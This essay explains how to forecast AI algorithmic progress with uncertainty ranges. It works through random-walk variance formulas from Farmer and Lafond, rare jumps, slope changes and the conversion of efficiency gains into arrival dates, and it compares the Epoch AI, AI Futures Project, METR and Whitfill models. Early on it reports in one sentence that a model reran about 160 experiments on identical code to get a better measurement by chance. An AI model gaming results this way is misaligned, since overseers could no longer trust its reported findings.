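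A plausible change in one conversion factor can turn a large miss into a near-perfect forecast. The comparison also favours him, because the ECI includes the gains that he treated separately as unhobbling. It tests only his total, which could be right even if compute grew more slowly than he expected and algorithms improved faster.

He predicted the timing of progress better than its path. Progress from GPT-4 to early 2024 was far slower than a straight line would suggest, and since then it has been faster than the average for the whole period. The June 2025 retrospective covered only the first half of this faster stretch, so it assessed his forecast using a year of above-average progress.

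His boldest forecast was that, with the extra effective compute, models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. In one session the model ran about 160 more experiments on identical code to get a better measurement by chance. In November, the newest models still fell short in Epoch AI's test on real work.

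## How to put the variance into a forecast

Aschenbrenner chose his range of 10x to 1,000x by judgement. A forecaster can also calculate a range from how unevenly a technology has improved in the past. AI's record is too short to test such a calculation properly, but two researchers at Oxford have tested one on other technologies.

### A formula tested on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre, milk and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. From every possible year in each product's record, they estimated the rate of improvement using the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost for up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

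They treated progress as a random walk with drift. For log-efficiency y, this means

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

where μ is the trend rate and the shock is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Later years do not undo a shock. If a lucky year leaves efficiency at twice the expected level, the forecast for every later year doubles too. An ordinary trend line treats the same deviation as temporary and predicts a return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

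The central forecast starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year. If τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate μ, the variance of the forecast error is

variance = K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first part, K²τ, comes from future shocks, which are independent, so their variances add. The second part, τ²K²/m, comes from error in the estimated rate. The rate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m, and because the same error repeats every year, that variance is multiplied by τ² after τ years. Future shocks contribute more until the forecast covers as many years as the data, and after that the error in the rate contributes more.

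Suppose ten years of data show an average rate of 3x a year with a K of 0.5, so that about two years in three bring between 1.8x and 4.9x. A forecast for four years ahead is then

median = 3⁴ = 81x

variance = 0.5² × (4 + 4²/10) = 1.4

standard deviation = √1.4 = 1.18

In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the log gain is 4.39 ± 1.52, which gives an 80% range of about 18x to 370x. If the forecaster also had to estimate K from those ten years, Student's t-distribution would be more accurate than the normal one and would widen the range to about 16x to 420x.

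The result depends heavily on K, and there is no good estimate of K for training efficiency. Treating the AlexNet records as a random walk gives a K of about 0.6, but nearly all of that comes from the two networks that appeared within eleven weeks of each other. Counting those two as one step reduces K to about 0.2.

Other technologies offer some guidance, because those that improved faster also improved less evenly. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relationship with two different curves, which imply a K of 0.54 or 0.86 for something that improves 3x a year. Both are extrapolations. The fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by 2.3x a year with a K of 0.83, and all but four of the others improved by about 12% a year or less. A K of 0.5 is plausible for AI, but so are the values calculated earlier for fields with fifty small or five larger discoveries a year:

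| Yearly volatility, K | 80% range after four years |
|---|---|
| 0.26 (fifty small discoveries a year) | 37x to 180x |
| 0.5 | 18x to 370x |
| 0.83 (five larger discoveries a year) | 6.5x to 1,000x |

### When good years come together

The simple formula assumes that a good year says nothing about the next one. In the cost data, good years tended to follow good years, and the squared forecast errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the following year. The variance becomes

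variance = K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

which reduces to the simple formula when θ is zero. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors best. In the worked example, it raises the variance from 1.4 to 2.3 and widens the range to about 12x to 570x.

The right θ for AI is unknown. Farmer and Lafond had decades of data on some products but still could not estimate θ reliably for each one, so they used a single value for all of them. Their individual estimates averaged only about 0.25. Some of the carry-over may come from how people record costs, since averaging prices over a calendar year can make neighbouring years look more alike than they are.

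Their tests probably make forecasting look a little easier than it is. They chose the 53 technologies by looking at the whole record, including the years they then forecast. That excluded nuclear power, whose cost rose. Even among the 53, progress over the longest periods tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

Training efficiency is also harder to observe than costs. The estimated rate depends only on the first and last values in the record, because the values in between cancel out. In the earlier illustration, the typical error for a single AI model, including differences between laboratories, was 1.3 on the log scale. An error of that size in both values would widen the range in the worked example from 18x–370x to about 14x–480x.

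### Doubt about the rate itself

With ten clean yearly changes, the standard error of the rate is 0.5/√10 = 0.16, which gives a range of 2.6x to 3.5x a year. The real evidence is much weaker. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho gives an 80% interval of 2x to 50x a year. Over four years, a constant 2x a year compounds to a factor of 16, and a constant 50x to a factor of 6.25 million.

Beside this, yearly luck hardly matters. If the log of the rate follows a bell curve with that 80% interval, its standard deviation, s, is 1.26 and its centre is 10x a year. The total variance is then

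variance = K²τ + s²τ² = 1.0 + 25.2 = 26.2

s²τ² replaces K²τ²/m because both describe uncertainty about the rate, and using both would count it twice. Adding yearly shocks, which make up 4% of the variance, widens the range only slightly, from between 16x and 6.25 million x to between about 14x and 7.1 million x.

A simulation can understate this uncertainty if it draws a new rate from the interval every year. High and low draws then cancel out, and the 80% range shrinks to between 400x and 250,000x. That would be right if the true rate varied randomly from year to year. If the rate is fixed but unknown, the simulation should draw it once and use it for all four years.

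The first step is to decide exactly which kind of progress to forecast, because someone who needs only the pre-training rate can justify a narrower range. After that, better data on the average rate would help more than better data on how that rate varies from year to year.

### Rare jumps

The normal distribution allows for good and bad years but makes a sudden tenfold advance very unlikely. To include such advances, suppose they arrive at random at an average rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Each adds 2.30 to log-efficiency, so together they add 0.46 a year on average. Ordinary progress must then be slower if the total is still to average 3x:

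ln 3 − 0.2 × ln 10 = 1.10 − 0.46 = 0.64, or 1.9x a year

Leaving ordinary progress at 3x would count the jumps twice, because the historical average already includes any that happened. Without yearly shocks, the outcomes after four years are:

| Jumps in four years | Probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 13x |
| One | 36% | 130x |
| Two | 14% | 1,300x |
| Three or more | 5% | 13,000x or more |

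The average log gain is the same as before, but the most likely single outcome is now 13x instead of 81x. Adding ordinary shocks with a K of 0.5 smooths the rows into one distribution, with a median of about 59x and an 80% range of about 6x to 1,800x. Without jumps, and with the average rate known exactly, that range would be 22x to 290x.

A short record can give a misleading picture of both the growth rate and its variance. In 37% of five-year periods, no jump happens. A forecaster with data from only such a period would measure a rate of 1.9x a year and predict 13x for the next four years. The predicted range would also be too narrow because it would leave out the jumps, which contribute 0.2 × 2.30² = 1.06 to the yearly variance, four times as much as the ordinary shocks. In 18% of five-year periods, there are two jumps, and the measured rate is 4.8x a year.

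Estimating how often jumps occur takes many years of data. A record must be 15 years long to have a 95% chance of containing at least one jump. Five years without a jump are still compatible with a rate as high as 0.6 a year, since even at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. The frequency of jumps in an AI forecast is therefore mostly a judgement, based on a few cases such as the Transformer and the first reasoning models.

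Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such heavy tails in the technologies they studied. When they simulated shocks with occasional extreme values, these increased the errors mainly in short-range forecasts, because extreme shocks tend to average out over longer periods. Jumps therefore matter more when forecasting the next few years of AI than when forecasting the next thirty.

### Changes in the slope

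A jump raises the level once, while a structural break changes the rate from then on. Forecasters usually respond to a suspected break by discarding the older data, but technology cost records give some reason for caution. When Farmer and Lafond estimated the rate from 4, 8, 12 and 16 years of data, the errors fell as they used more, about as fast as they would have if the true rates had been constant. Breaks did happen in some of these technologies, but they were not large or common enough to make old data useless.

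Suppose efficiency grew by 3x a year for eight years and then by 6x a year for two. The ten-year average is 3.4x and gives a four-year forecast of 140x. The last two years alone give 1,300x. With a K of 0.5, two years at 6x are about seven times as likely if the true rate has doubled as they are if it is still 3x. A forecaster who had put the chance of such a doubling at 10% should now put it at about 43%. (That is somewhat generous to the break, since the forecaster picked 6x because it fitted the last two years.)

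The best forecast is a mixture in which 57% of the simulations continue at 3x and 43% continue at 6x. A single line between the two would match neither explanation. When Epoch AI tested for an acceleration in AI capabilities, the curve that performed best treated a change in level separately from a change in slope. Separating them is sensible here too, because a one-time jump raises a four-year forecast much less than a lasting change in slope does.

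More breaks may follow. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, asks in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope. A simple version would give each year a 10% chance that the yearly factor doubles or halves, with either equally likely. If q is the yearly chance and d the change in the log rate, this adds about

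q × d² × τ³/3

to the variance. With d equal to ln 2, that is 1.0 after four years, as much as all the yearly shocks in the worked example, and 8.2 after eight. The four-year range widens from 18x–370x to about 11x–600x. The errors in Farmer and Lafond's tests did not grow this quickly, so lasting changes of slope were probably rarer or smaller in the technologies they studied.

### One surprising model

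A forecaster also has to decide how much to change the forecast after a single unexpected result. Suppose the forecast for the coming year is 3x growth in efficiency, but the growth measured from a new model is 9x. If the measurement is perfect, the estimated level of efficiency should rise to 3 times the forecast level. The slope should rise much less, from 3x to 3.3x, because the new year is only one of eleven.

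When measurements are imperfect, part of the surprise is probably measurement error. Let V be the variance of next year's true value, which is K²(1 + 1/m), or 0.275 in the worked example, and let e be the standard deviation of the measurement error. Then the level should move by a fraction V/(V + e²) of the surprise on the log scale, and the slope by a fraction (K²/m)/(V + e²).

| Type of evidence | Error, e | Level compared with the forecast | New trend rate |
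|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 0 | 3x higher | 3.3x |
| Careful retraining of old and new methods | 0.3 | 2.3x higher | 3.2x |
| One model from one laboratory | 1.3 | 1.2x higher | 3.0x |

The errors in the last two rows are illustrative. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knew last year's level, and a less certain starting point would justify a larger change in level. Even so, one model should rarely change the slope by much. A forecaster who doubled the slope for the whole field after Claude Mythos Preview would have done badly, because later record scores stayed close to the old line. Several surprises in the same direction would be stronger evidence of a change in slope, because errors from separate laboratories tend to cancel out while a real change remains.

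### Why the average is misleading

On a log scale, the worked example is symmetrical around 81x. Converted back to ordinary multiples, it has a long upper tail, which raises the average above the median:

average = median × e^(variance/2) = 81 × e^0.7 = 163x

The average is twice the median, although more than 70% of outcomes fall below it. 

The median compute needed for a fixed capability is 1/81 of today's, but the average is 1/40, because the cases where progress is slow pull the average up. So "the average forecast" can mean 163x if the forecaster averages the efficiency gain, or 40x if they average the compute needed.

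When the rate is very uncertain, the average is no longer useful. For the 2x to 50x interval, the median is 10,000x and the average is about 5 billion x. Nearly all of that average comes from simulations with implausibly fast progress. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median for a similar reason. The median does not require an estimate of the variance, and errors in the estimated rate distort it less.

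### From efficiency to dates

Most people who forecast algorithmic progress want to know when AI will reach some capability, and that depends on effective compute. If physical training compute grows 4.1x a year, it grows 280x in four years, and effective compute grows by a median of about 23,000x, with an 80% range of 5,000x to 100,000x. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress still changes the result by a factor of 4.6 in either direction, but it is smaller relative to the total growth. The standard deviation is 12% of the central log gain in effective compute, compared with 27% for algorithmic progress alone.

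This assumes that the forecaster knows how fast compute will grow. If four years of compute growth had a standard deviation of 1.0 on the log scale and were independent of algorithmic progress, the combined standard deviation would be 1.55. If the two were perfectly correlated, it would be 2.18. They are probably somewhat correlated, because the same investment pays for both.

The variance is even smaller in a forecast of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a model's time horizon grows roughly with effective compute to the power of 0.45. If so, an efficiency gain of 18x to 370x multiplies the time horizon by only 3.7 to 15, or about one doubling either side of the median.

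To turn a range of gains into a range of dates, suppose a capability needs F times today's effective compute, which grows by g a year on the log scale. The chance of having enough after τ years is approximately

P = Φ[(gτ − ln F) / (K√(τ + τ²/m))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond used the same method to estimate when solar panels would become cheaper than a competing technology. These are the results for two targets that the median path reaches after exactly four years:

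| Growth in physical compute | Target | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81x | 2.9 years | 4.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 4.1x a year | 23,000x | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.7 years |

Late arrivals miss the forecast date by more than early ones do, because slow progress takes longer to cover the remaining distance. Uncertainty about the rate also matters more here, though less so than for efficiency. If compute grows at 4.1x a year, the second target takes 4.8 years when algorithms improve by 2x a year and 1.9 years when they improve by 50x. A 390,000-fold difference in efficiency becomes a difference of less than three years in arrival time. For a target twice as far away on the log scale, the difference would be almost six years.

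METR's original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), makes the same point about slopes and levels. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If that doubled every 218 days, models would reach one working month after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 218 days later. If the doubling time were four months, which Kokotajlo gives as the more recent pace, the date would be more than two years sooner.

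### What existing forecasts leave out

Epoch AI published an interactive model in 2023 for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It combines growth in spending, hardware and algorithms into effective compute, and compares that with an uncertain estimate of how much transformative AI needs. For algorithms, it starts from the image-recognition estimate of 2.5x a year, with an 80% interval of about 1.8x to 6x, and adjusts it for possible differences in other kinds of AI.

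Each simulation in Epoch AI's extrapolation draws one rate of algorithmic progress and keeps it, except that progress slows gradually as efficiency approaches a limit. This handles uncertainty about the rate correctly but leaves out yearly shocks, jumps and sudden breaks. The 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI ran from 2025 to 2084, with a median of 2029. That range reflects only uncertainty about fixed quantities such as growth rates, limits and the compute required. Epoch AI presented the result to illustrate what extrapolation implies, separate from its researchers' overall views.

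The AI Futures Project's more detailed model extrapolates METR's time horizons, but growth can slow if compute or staff become scarce, and speed up if AI takes over research or each doubling becomes easier than the last. Like Epoch AI's model, it runs many simulations with different settings. Its published description mentions no random shocks within a simulation, and Kokotajlo's question about new paradigms suggests that it has no yearly chance of a break in the trend.

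The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. Eli Lifland moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would arrive from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later by a year and widened them in both directions. These adjustments are hard to check, but leaving them out would mean assuming the model is correct.

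Their revisions show that this assumption would be wrong. Improvements to the model delayed its median for full coding automation by three to five years, a bigger change than the new evidence had made to their views. Kokotajlo's median then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Project's 33. It criticises the larger model for depending too much on one parameter, which controls whether doublings get easier and could by itself move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

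More data will not necessarily narrow such forecasts. The AI Futures Project said that another year of evidence should reduce the uncertainty on average, but that evidence of slower progress could increase it. Later dates are more spread out, partly because compute and staff will probably grow more slowly by then. In its second update of 2026, the project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence, which fits this pattern.

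Whitfill and colleagues ask the narrower question of how time horizons would change if compute grew more slowly. In their theory, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons, because compute also limits the experiments behind algorithmic progress. When they add human researchers to the theory, the reduction is about 45% instead of 50%. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they project that a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

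Those dates have no range because the forecast does not use the paper's wide interval for algorithmic progress. They also depend heavily on the shape of the relationship between compute and time horizon. There are weak signs in the data that extra compute helps less at larger scales, and allowing for this lengthens the delay for a one-week task from two years to seven. The theory also rules out the possibility of AI researchers accelerating progress without more compute.

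Tying a forecast to inputs does not by itself make it more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. The two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, as expected if production grows at a steady rate, because the two methods then predict nearly the same thing. They differ when the input's growth rate changes, the case Whitfill and colleagues consider.

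| Model | Doubt about the rate | Yearly shocks | Jumps | Changes in slope | Compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond | From past variation | Yes | Only as part of K | Only as they affected past errors | Not included |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | One draw per simulation | No | No | Gradual slowdown near a limit | Varies between simulations |
| AI Futures Project | Settings vary between simulations | None described | None described | From inputs, automation and easier doublings | Slows over time |
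| Whitfill and colleagues | Estimated but not carried into the dates | No | No | Only when compute growth changes | One path at a time |

### A procedure

None of these models covers every source of variance, but a short simulation can combine them:

1. Decide what to forecast, such as pre-training efficiency at the leading laboratories, and measure it against the same older method throughout.
2. Estimate the average rate from the longest comparable record. Take its uncertainty from the disagreement between methods as well as from the statistical error of any one of them.
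3. Choose a yearly volatility and, if jumps seem likely, their size and frequency. Reduce ordinary progress so that the total still matches the historical average.
4. If the slope may have changed recently, give the old and new slopes separate probabilities. Add a yearly chance of further changes for forecasts that go beyond a few years.
5. Run several thousand simulations. Draw the average rate once in each, but draw new shocks and jumps every year. Let compute growth vary too, and connect it to algorithmic progress if the same budgets drive both.
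6. Report the median, the 80% range and the chance of reaching the target by each date. Then change K, the frequency of jumps and the range of rates one at a time to see which matters most.
7. Backtest the method. Hide everything after some past date, make the forecast again using only what was known then, and repeat this for later dates. About 80% of the outcomes should fall inside the 80% ranges.

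Epoch AI's test of capability trends is an example of the last step with AI data. Its researchers measured errors up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. They filled in values for the days between releases so that a burst of new models would not count more than a quiet period. They also removed observations to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

A backtest on AI alone can catch only large mistakes. A supposed 80% range that really covers only 60% of outcomes would still contain at least eight out of ten independent outcomes about one time in six. Forecasts for overlapping periods provide even less evidence, because one unusual year affects several of them. It is therefore worth running the same method on older technologies with long records, as Farmer and Lafond did, and widening the ranges if too many outcomes fall outside them.
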